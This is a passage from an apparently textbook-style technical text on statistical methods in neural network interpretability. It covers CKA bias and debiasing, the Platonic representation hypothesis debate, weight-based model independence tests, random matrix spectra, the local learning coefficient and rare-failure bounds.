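To find out whether two networks have learned the same thing, a researcher can run both on the same inputs and compare how each network's representations arrange those inputs relative to one another. Comparing the representation vectors number by number doesn't work, because they may differ in length and the fifth neuron of one network normally doesn't correspond to the fifth neuron of the other.

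### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to do this. In its usual linear form, it has three steps:

1. Record each network's representations of the same n inputs, and subtract from every activation its average over the inputs.
2. For every pair of inputs i and j, compute the dot product of their representations in the first network, Kᵢⱼ, and in the second, Lᵢⱼ.
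3. Compare the two tables of dot products:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

The sums run over all pairs, including i = j, so CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. The numerator is the HSIC from the independence test for circuits, up to a constant.

Rotating a representation or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Suppose one network's representation varies equally in 100 directions, and a second network's is the same except that one direction is stretched tenfold. A linear probe can read the same information from both, yet their CKA is 0.20. Even two networks that behave identically can have a low CKA, because a network's outputs usually determine its representation only up to a linear map.

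### A score of 0.80 for unrelated networks

Suppose two networks have nothing in common. Both have representations of width p, and every activation is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Ignoring the small effect of centring, the plain estimate of CKA works out as follows:

- Each diagonal entry, Kᵢᵢ or Lᵢᵢ, is a sum of p squares, so it is about p.
- Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that average zero, so its variance is p.
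- In the numerator, the off-diagonal products cancel out and the n diagonal products add up to about np².
- In the denominator, Σ Kᵢⱼ² is about np² + n²p = np(p + n), and so is Σ Lᵢⱼ².

Dividing gives

CKA ≈ np² / (np(p + n)) = p / (p + n)

With a width of 4,096 and 1,000 inputs, the score is 4,096/5,096, or about 0.80, although the true similarity is zero. It would take about 405,000 inputs to bring the score down to 0.01.

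If the widths are p and q, the formula becomes √( p/(p + n) × q/(q + n) ). In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71, and plain CKA rose steeply with width. They also compared image networks with human brain recordings. Plain CKA hardly changed when they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different image.

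Real representations usually have a smaller bias than the normal example because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of plain CKA over all shuffles of the inputs:

√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1), where d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

and the λᵢ are a layer's variances along its principal directions. The quantity d is an effective dimension, equal to 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions. If both layers have d = 50, the chance level for 1,000 inputs is only 0.05. But d differs between layers and between models, so a rise in CKA may reflect a rise in d. Even noise can increase the score, since it adds variance in every direction. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports this effect for language models, and reports that it disappears with the debiased estimator.

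### Removing the bias

The bias comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself. The debiased estimator sets them to zero and adjusts the centring to match. With kᵢ and lᵢ as the row sums of the two tables after this change, it replaces each of the three sums in CKA with the corresponding version of

HSICᵤ = [ Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2) ] / ( n(n − 3) )

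Here K and L are the tables without the initial centring, because the formula does the centring itself. If the inputs are randomly paired, debiased CKA averages exactly zero whatever the width, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. It can be slightly negative. In the brain study, it was zero for shuffled and random data. It was slightly positive for the correctly paired fMRI data but not for magnetic recordings of the same kind of task, although plain CKA had made those recordings seem well aligned.

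This corrects for a limited sample of inputs but not for a limited sample of neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. The denominator compares each recorded population with itself, so every neuron is compared with itself, which makes the denominator too large. Suppose activity in a brain region varies equally in 50 directions, and two teams each record 100 neurons that mix these directions at random. The true CKA is 1, but even with unlimited inputs the teams would measure a CKA of about 100/(100 + 50), or 0.67. The problem doesn't arise for a researcher who records every activation in a layer and makes claims only about that layer.

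For other measures, or as a check, a researcher can use a permutation null. She shuffles the inputs of one network, recomputes the score many times, and applies the Monte Carlo formula for the p-value. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also use the shuffles to rescale the score. If s is the observed score, τ the 95th percentile of the shuffled and observed scores together, and 1 the highest possible score, the calibrated score is

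(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.85 with τ = 0.81 becomes 0.21.

Researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and two networks with 32 and 24 layers have 768 such pairs. Gröger and colleagues therefore apply each shuffle to all layers at once and compare the observed maximum with the maximum from each shuffle, as in the best-layer test for probes.

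Rejecting this null hypothesis shows only that the two sets of representations are related in some way. A shared response to text length would be enough to reject it. A more demanding test compares the similarity between trained networks with the similarity between untrained ones. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), randomly initialised language models were more similar to each other than trained ones were. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the similarity between trained models comes from their shared architecture. That is plausible, but subtracting the untrained baseline from the trained models' similarity wouldn't show how much, because training may have replaced the original similarity with a different kind.

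### Does the score respond to the right changes?

An unbiased similarity measure may still measure the wrong thing. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a measure is sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and insensitive to changes that don't.

CKA can understate or overstate how much information two representations share. The tenfold stretch lowered it to 0.20 without removing any information. Deleting the 99 unstretched directions from the stretched representation removes nearly everything a probe could read, but the CKA between the versions before and after the deletion is 0.995, because the one remaining direction dominates the dot products.

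*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, includes two kinds of test. Some compare similarity scores with the networks' outputs, for example by checking whether pairs of networks with lower scores differ more in accuracy. Accuracy is a rough standard, since two classifiers that are each right 80 per cent of the time may agree on as few as 60 per cent of examples. Other tests use networks whose relationships are known from how they were built, so these tests don't depend on outputs. A measure that does well on either kind of test can be trusted only for the kinds of difference the benchmark contains.

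### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

Their main evidence used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the 10 nearest neighbours according to a vision model, then the 10 nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model. The score, called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common. It tended to be higher for language models that were better at predicting text, but the overlaps are modest. In a replication with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, the score was 0.135, so an image and its caption shared 1.35 neighbours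 out of 10 on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

The chance level of this overlap is k/(n − 1), which, unlike the chance level of CKA, doesn't depend on the width of the network. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated both measures for 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They also found no agreement on the distances between neighbours. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

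The second half of that conclusion is uncertain. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and the 204 pairs reuse a much smaller number of models, so they are far from independent. Shi, Han and colleagues also show that calibrating the highest score over layers can itself remove or reverse a trend. The threshold follows the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that match best. In this invented example, the chance level at the best-matching layers is 0.05 for both models:

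| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score over layer pairs | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Threshold, set by other layers | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Calibrated score | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The larger model's match is 0.35 above chance, compared with 0.25 for the smaller model, but its calibrated score is lower. The p-values are still valid, since they only test whether there is any relationship, but the comparison between models is misleading. For the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi, Han and colleagues instead calibrated at the middle or last layer, using the original study's preprocessing, the trend with model size kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its chance level is zero at every layer.

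Even a real gap between the two measures doesn't necessarily mean that networks have learned different relationships. If one network's distances are the squares of another's, every input has the same neighbours in both, but their CKA is generally below 1. Shi, Han and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified model of contrastive learning, which trains networks to place matching items close together. Given enough data, two training objectives produce the same ordering of distances but not the same distances.

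The evidence from neighbours is also limited by the small number of images. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, and some may be included only because nothing closer was available. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours among as many as 15 million image–text pairs. With k = 10, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLlama fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but the two models almost never agree on the closest matches. The overlap was stable when k stayed at 1 per cent of the collection.

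Shi, Han and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the finer scale, since a fixed k covers shorter distances as the collection grows. Koepke and colleagues agree that the scale changes, but point out that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The scale alone therefore doesn't explain why agreement between vision and language models nearly vanished. A reasonable interpretation is that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories, such as cars, but not on which cars are most alike.

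*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for shared structure in the relationships between inputs, separately from their exact distances. One of its measures compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. The paper takes the growing overlap between trees as a sign of global convergence. But every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi, Han and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models. The overlap therefore mostly repeats the evidence from single nearest neighbours.

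It is also unclear whether the trend continues in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment with vision models levels off when capability is measured by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued with two measures closer to text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend persists in newer models, even after calibration, if the captions are informative enough. Both papers find that vision and language models are still much less similar to each other than models of the same kind are. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions increased alignment up to about 100 to 250 words but didn't close this gap.

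The evidence still supports the claims that vision and language models share coarse neighbourhoods well above chance, and that this agreement grew with capability among the models first studied. The raw rise in CKA is not good evidence of convergence, and nobody has shown that the two kinds of model agree on fine detail.

### Testing whether two models were trained independently

Similar representations don't show whether one network was copied from another, since networks trained separately on the same data may also have them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for copying using the weights. The null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. This holds if training started from independent random weights, even if the models learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

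The test uses the hidden units in the MLPs. If a researcher reorders these units and moves each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network computes exactly the same function. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Before training, all hidden units get their weights from the same distribution, so every order of the units is equally likely.
2. Training treats all units alike. Shuffling the units before training would lead to the same network as shuffling them afterwards.
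3. The trained network is therefore exchangeable with its shuffled copies.
4. If the second model is independent of the first, it has no reason to resemble the original order more than a shuffled one.

The Monte Carlo formula then gives a valid p-value, and with random tie-breaking its distribution under the null hypothesis is exact. The shuffles take the place of new training runs, so the test requires no retraining. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy, trained further from the first model's weights, unit 17 in one will still resemble unit 17 in the other, and the original order will match better than the shuffled ones.

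With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, which is too high for testing hundreds of pairs. Zhu and colleagues therefore also use a faster version. They match the units of the two models one to one by cosine similarity, then calculate the rank correlation between the positions of matched units. If the models are independent, the matching is random, so the correlation should be near zero. With 10,000 units, its standard error is 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 would be ten standard errors from zero. The p-values come from a t-distribution, which is a close approximation with this many units. Units in different layers can be shuffled separately, so the layers' p-values are independent and can be combined into one.

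Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 open models with the same architecture as Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. The two faster tests gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. These included Llama 2 and Llemma, which started from Llama 2's weights and was trained on another 750 billion tokens. For Llama 2 and the original Llama, which are independent, the same tests gave p-values of 0.60 and 0.25. Comparing the models' outputs was less reliable, because Llama 2's predictions differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of the original Llama.

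The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was not independent of Llama 2-70B. To check for false alarms, the team trained two models on the same data from different random weights. At four stages of training, the p-values from the three tests with a guarantee ranged from 0.06 to 0.93.

The guarantee holds as long as one of the two models meets the assumptions about initial weights and training, so a developer can test a suspected copy without trusting whoever made it. Standard training methods such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam treat all units alike, unlike a method that set each unit's learning rate according to its position. Dropout requires a more general version of the theorem, which the paper also proves.

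However, someone who wants to hide a copy can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The p-value would remain valid, but the test would probably miss the copy. To detect such copies, Zhu and colleagues match the units twice, using two different sets of activations inside each MLP, and check whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling the units changes both matchings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the copy. This version also works across architectures, and Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which layers Meta had reused from Llama 3.1-8B in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

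It has no exact guarantee. Its scores for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, but 141 pairs are too few to show how often an independent pair would score below one in a million. Neither version can distinguish between one model descending from the other and both descending from a third.

Both versions need the weights of the two models, which companies often keep private. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes exact tests that use the other model's responses or text instead of its weights. But the developer must have the training data for their own model, and either collect a large amount of text from the other model or retrain several models for comparison.

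## Estimating structure from the weights and the loss surface

Most of the methods so far require running inputs through the network, but random matrix theory uses only the weights. It predicts what an untrained weight matrix looks like, so researchers can look for ways a trained matrix departs from that prediction. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, describes how the loss (the number that training minimises) changes when the weights change.

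### The spectrum of an untrained matrix

A weight matrix W stretches some directions of its input more than others. In its singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ, the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal of S holds the stretching factors, called singular values.

Suppose W has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, the singular values ν of a large matrix of this kind have the density

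p(ν) = √( (ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²) ) / (πσ²mν), where ν± = σ(√n ± √m)

and practically none fall outside the edges ν₋ and ν₊. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with entry variance 1/4,096, σ is 1/64 and both square roots are 64, so the edges are 0 and 2. Chance moves the largest singular value by only about 0.003, so a value of 2.1 in a trained matrix is clear evidence against random entries. A 1,024 × 4,096 matrix with the same variance has edges at 0.5 and 1.5, so it can also have unusually small values.

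A spectrum inside the edges is weaker evidence that nothing was learned. If training adds one direction of strength s, unrelated to the random part, to the square matrix, the largest singular value moves to s + 1/s when s is above 1 but stays near 2 otherwise. A direction of strength 2 therefore produces an outlier at 2.5, while one of strength 0.9 produces none.

The edges also depend on σ, which changes during training. A single outlier of 30 in the square matrix would raise the variance of its entries by 22 per cent and the estimated upper edge from 2 to 2.21, which could hide smaller outliers. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) instead fitted the variance and the upper edge to the observed spectrum. They concluded that a large part of the weights stays random after training and that a few large singular values hold what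 the network learned.

### Small singular values in transformers

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the spectra of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama 3.1 8B with the Marchenko–Pastur prediction for random matrices. In all three models, the query matrices, which help determine which tokens each attention head attends to, had larger outliers than the attention-output matrices, which stayed closer to the prediction.

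To check whether the outliers were related to the data, the team compared each matrix's input directions with the principal directions of the activations entering it. In one of BERT's MLP matrices, the directions beyond either edge had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their best match. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.12 with its best match. Directions between the edges had much lower similarity than those beyond them.

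Staats and colleagues then split each matrix's singular values by size into ten equal groups and set one group at a time to zero. In Pythia, removing the largest values always did a lot of damage. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. Compressing a model by discarding its smallest singular values could therefore remove something important.

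They also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the values before fine-tuning hardly affected accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply. Staats and colleagues conclude that these values become important during fine-tuning. The comparison alone doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning could compensate for the earlier removal but not the later one. They also suggest that removing small values from a model trained to behave safely might undo that training, but they didn't test safety in this experiment.

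In their appendix, they warn against the opposite mistake of treating random-looking weights as dispensable. They trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at random values. When they removed singular values making up 80 per cent of the total in those layers, accuracy fell from 46 per cent to chance, because the later layers had learned to work with those particular random matrices. The same treatment lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5 to 50 per cent. Marchenko–Pastur outliers can show where training changed the weights, but a layer without outliers may still be essential.

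### Heavy tails as a measure of quality

In many trained networks the large singular values trail off gradually, without a clear edge. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, described this tail with a power law. If x is the square of a singular value, the density in the tail is proportional to x^(−α). With k values above a cutoff x₀, the usual estimate of the exponent is

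α̂ = 1 + k / Σ ln(xᵢ/x₀)

Researchers examined nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 network designs. The power-law exponent was between 2 and 4 for 70 to 80 per cent of the matrices and below 2 for another 10 to 20 per cent. They associated smaller exponents with better performance on new data. If that holds, anyone could judge a published model without test data. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes measures of this kind as unusually strong indicators of quality.

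The source of the heavy tails is less clear. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) notes that they could result from correlations between weights or from a few very large weights. A researcher can check by shuffling the entries of the trained matrix, which keeps the size of every weight but destroys the correlations. If the heavy tail survives, large individual weights are enough to explain it.

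*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) rejects the use of such measures to judge quality. Its first argument concerns networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but makes the first layer's largest singular value ten times larger. This rules out measures based on the size of the singular values, but not α, which depends only on their ratios.

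To test α, they trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8 per cent accuracy, and the average exponent in every layer was within the range from 2 to 6 that the theory associates with good training. They then replaced the weights of one layer at a time. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer to its starting weights reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, although the layer's exponent often ended up far outside the range. Giving any layer fresh random weights reduced accuracy to about chance, yet the exponents were distributed much as before. Exponents within the range are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to be accurate.

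Part of this test requires telling the starting weights apart from the fresh ones. No measure that uses only a single layer can do this, because both sets of weights come from the same distribution. They differ in how well they fit the trained layers around them.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same in language models. They replaced layers of GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large with random weights, ten times per layer, and found rank correlations of only −0.04 and −0.13 between the exponent α and the model's performance. But much of the variation in α among random matrices is noise, since their spectra have no power-law tail. The result is a good reason not to diagnose single layers by their exponents, though it doesn't contradict the original claim, which compared fully trained models.

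In a further experiment, the team held the exponents between 2 and 6, between 10 and 12, or between 18 and 20 throughout training, and the networks reached roughly 90 per cent accuracy in all three cases. An exponent in the recommended range is therefore not necessary for recognising digits. In other runs, the final exponent depended partly on the initial one, so the exponents typical of published models may partly reflect how initial weights are usually chosen.

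α could still help someone choose between published models even if changing it does nothing, in the way that a barometer helps to predict rain. But good published models also tend to share sizes and training methods, so the comparison would have to match models on these. The dispute is not over. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) appeared a month before the critique, and its title takes the predictive power for granted.

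### Why counting parameters fails

Rescaling two layers of a ReLU network is one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function. This is a problem for classical statistics, which usually measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, adds a penalty of (d/2) ln n for a dataset of n examples. Its derivation assumes that every small change in the parameters changes the predictions, so the loss curves upwards in all d directions around its minimum.

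A linear network with 10 inputs, 3 hidden units and 10 outputs computes W₂W₁x and has 60 weights. For any invertible 3 × 3 matrix G, replacing W₂ with W₂G and W₁ with G⁻¹W₁ leaves the outputs unchanged, because G and its inverse cancel. G contains nine numbers, so the weights can move in nine independent directions without changing the outputs. At most 51 independent directions affect the outputs, so a complexity penalty based on all 60 weights is too large.

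In nonlinear networks, the number of free directions can differ from one set of weights to another, and along some directions the loss rises more slowly than any parabola. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to deal with such cases.

### The local learning coefficient

The theory replaces the parameter count with a measure of volume. Let w* be a minimum of the loss L, averaged over the whole population of possible data. Within a small region around w*, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is less than ε above L(w*). As ε shrinks towards zero,

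V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It describes the weights, so it is a different quantity from the dimension of a layer's representations.

Simple losses show how it works:

| Loss near the minimum | Weights with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | An interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
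| w⁴ | An interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of area πε | 1 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | A strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the interval for w² becomes 100 times shorter, but the interval for w⁴ becomes only 10 times shorter. A flat minimum therefore has a low λ, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. When the loss curves upwards in every direction, λ is d/2, the classical value. The linear network above has λ = 51/2 = 25.5 instead of 30, provided that the function it has to learn requires all three hidden units. If the function requires fewer, λ is even lower.

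In Bayesian statistics, λ ln n replaces the penalty (d/2) ln n, and the expected error on new data exceeds its minimum by about λ/n. Smoothly changing the coordinates of the weights can change c but not λ, so rescaling the layers doesn't affect λ.

λ measures how precisely a particular model's weights have to be set, which can differ from the difficulty of the task. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, illustrate this with a model that has one weight w and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). Suppose f₁ simply returns its input and f₂ is a huge random table. At w = 1 the model computes f₁, and λ is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes f₂, and λ is only 1/16, because w⁸ hardly changes near zero. The complicated function has the lower coefficient.

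### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume in a space of millions of weights directly. Lau and colleagues estimate λ by drawing sets of weights near the trained ones and averaging their loss:

λ̂ = nβ( average sampled loss − L(w*) ), with β = 1/ln n

where L is now the loss on the n examples. The probability of drawing a set of weights w is proportional to

exp( −nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

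The first term favours weights with a low loss, and the second, whose strength is γ, keeps the draws close to w*.

The formula works because flatter directions contribute less. If γ is ignored and t stands for nβ, a loss of w² gives draws that are normally distributed with variance 1/(2t), so t times the average loss is 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, it is 1/4. Both values equal λ for their loss. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400. If the trained network has a loss of 3.000 and the draws have an average loss of 3.010, the estimate is 72,400 × 0.010 = 724.

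Drawing weights exactly from this distribution would require the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a small random batch instead:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient on a random batch of examples.
3. Move the weights by (η/2)( −nβ × gradient + γ(w* − w) ), where η is the step size, and add random noise with variance η to every weight.
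4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, discard the early losses, and average the rest.

This takes about as much computation per step as ordinary training, but random batches and a finite step size remove the guarantee that the draws come from the right distribution.

### Checks where the answer is known

The exact learning coefficient is known for very few networks. The most realistic of these are deep linear networks, which multiply many matrices together. Miki Aoyagi derived the formula for them. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) generated random deep linear networks of varying depth and width, with up to 100 million weights. To make the networks more realistic, they gave each matrix a 50 per cent chance of having a random, usually reduced, rank. Their estimates closely followed the theoretical values across several orders of magnitude, both at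 known minima and at weights found by training. But errors of 10 or 20 per cent are hard to see on plots that cover such a wide range. The formula also gives the lowest coefficient over all the minima, while Furman and Lau estimated the coefficient at one minimum. They expect the two values to be close but don't know that they are.

They also compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This supports the use of SGLD for sampling but doesn't confirm that the estimated coefficient is correct, since the true coefficient of that network is unknown. The estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled two layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they had to adjust each layer's step size by hand using the known factor, which they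 point out isn't possible in practice.

No one has calculated the coefficient of a deep nonlinear network, so the estimates for transformers can't be checked against a true value. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks that differ in only one respect. In an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimate and better accuracy on new images, even when the training loss had reached zero in every run.

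### Stages, attention heads and susceptibilities

Researchers can estimate the coefficient at many points in training and look for changes. In a deep linear network, Furman and Lau found that the estimate rose each time the loss dropped and the network began to compute a map of higher rank. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that Hoogland and colleagues used the coefficient to mark stages of learning in small transformers. George Wang and colleagues introduced a refined coefficient, computed by varying only one component's weights, and used it to distinguish the roles of attention heads in models with known mechanisms.

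Susceptibilities ask how a component would respond to different data. Suppose the mix of texts shifts slightly, so the loss changes from L to L + hΔL for a small h, and let φ be some quantity tied to one attention head. The average of φ over the sampled weights then changes at the rate

χ = −nβ Cov(φ, ΔL)

where the covariance is over the same draws. The researcher can therefore estimate the response to more computer code, for example, without retraining the network. Contributions from individual tokens add up to the total, which makes it possible to see which tokens a head responds to.

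Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied susceptibilities to small language models. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, explain why susceptibilities might group tokens sensibly. They treat the probabilities of each next token after each context as a large table and split it into patterns using singular value decomposition. Two sequences that share the strongest patterns and differ only in weak ones should have similar susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet (2026) extend this work in *Patterning*. Ji and colleagues cite applications of the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion.

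Estimating thousands of covariances from a limited number of draws again raises the problem of multiple testing. Clusters of tokens need to be compared with clusters from shuffled draws, and they depend on the same sampler as the coefficient.

### Sampler settings, unfinished training and finite data

Ji and colleagues examined the SGLD sampler in Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size, and the model's predictions changed. The resulting average describes a wide area of the loss surface rather than the surroundings of the trained network. When they increased γ enough to preserve the predictions, the loss no longer noticeably influenced the draws.

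They therefore drew small random perturbations themselves and accepted only those that left the predictions nearly unchanged. Within that region the loss was almost exactly a parabola, and the estimate was almost entirely a measure of ordinary curvature. If μᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the estimate is

½ Σ tμᵢ / (tμᵢ + γ)

Here t is again nβ. A direction counts as one half if tμᵢ is much larger than γ, and hardly at all if tμᵢ is much smaller. In Pythia-1B the curvatures had no gap between large and small values, so more directions counted as t increased. Over part of the range studied, a hundredfold increase in t raised the estimate about sixteenfold. The estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports t and γ with it.

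The theory also assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches one. If the lowest loss nearby is g below L(w*), the estimate falls from λ to roughly λ − nβg. In the earlier case of a million examples, a gap of only 0.01 would lower the estimate by 724, and a larger gap could make it negative. The true λ is never negative, so a negative estimate usually means that the sampler found better weights. A positive estimate may have the same bias, but its sign does not reveal it. Early checkpoints are furthest from a minimum, which complicates comparisons across training.

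Finally, λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, while the estimate uses a finite dataset. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates close enough to zero, so λ is 1/2. But with nβ = 72,400, typical draws are far enough from zero that the first term dominates, and the estimate is about 1/4. The coefficient in the theorems is 1/2, but 1/4 is more useful for predicting how the network responds to perturbations of that size.

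For these reasons, a researcher should record how far the draws move from the starting weights and whether the network's predictions stay similar, repeat the sampling with different seeds, and plot the estimate against γ and β. A change in the estimate during training is more convincing if it appears across a range of settings.

### From a complexity number to a mechanism

Even an exact coefficient wouldn't show what a component does or how much it matters. Ji and colleagues give the example of a prediction sθ with normally distributed noise, where the weight θ is trained to be 1 and s is a fixed scale. The coefficient is 1/2 for every s above zero, but the effect of setting θ to zero grows with s², so it can be very small or very large.

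Redundancy causes another mismatch. Suppose the output is a + b − ab and both weights are 1. Either weight is then enough on its own, like the two units in the earlier example of redundant pathways. Each weight has a refined coefficient of zero, like an unused weight, but varying both together gives a coefficient of 1/2. As with ablation, the researcher would have to measure groups of components.

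To test how well the two kinds of evidence agree, Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components that helps Pythia-1B match brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 points in training. In the final model, the rank correlation between a component's estimated coefficient and the effect of ablating it was 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

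They also tracked each component's total curvature during training. After they adjusted for the model's overall loss, the size of its weights and the training step, the median correlation between changes in curvature and changes in ablation effect was 0.51. The correlation fell to 0.26 when they replaced each component's ablation effect with that of another component chosen at random. But it was still 0.50 when they used the median ablation effect over all components, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the whole model shared.

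Ji and colleagues got much better results with a simpler measure: how sharply the predictions changed when they scaled a component's output slightly up and down. This correlated with the ablation effect at 0.97, and once they accounted for it, total curvature added almost nothing. The high correlation is unsurprising, since zero ablation scales the same output all the way to zero. For a researcher who wants to know which components matter for a task, a small intervention on the output takes less computation and is more specific than sampling the weights.

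## Carrying a finding over to inputs that were not sampled

When a researcher ablates a circuit or tests a probe on sampled prompts, her confidence interval applies to the distribution the prompts came from, not to prompts from elsewhere. This is enough for many findings, but it is a serious limitation if she wants to know whether a network ever does something harmful, because the inputs that matter may be extremely rare or may not exist yet.

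### No failures in 10,000 inputs

Suppose she runs a network on n independent inputs and never sees the behaviour she is worried about. If its true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives a clean sample 5 per cent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a researcher who tests 10,000 sampled inputs without a failure can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. The sample sizes for worst-case circuit evaluation come from the same formula.

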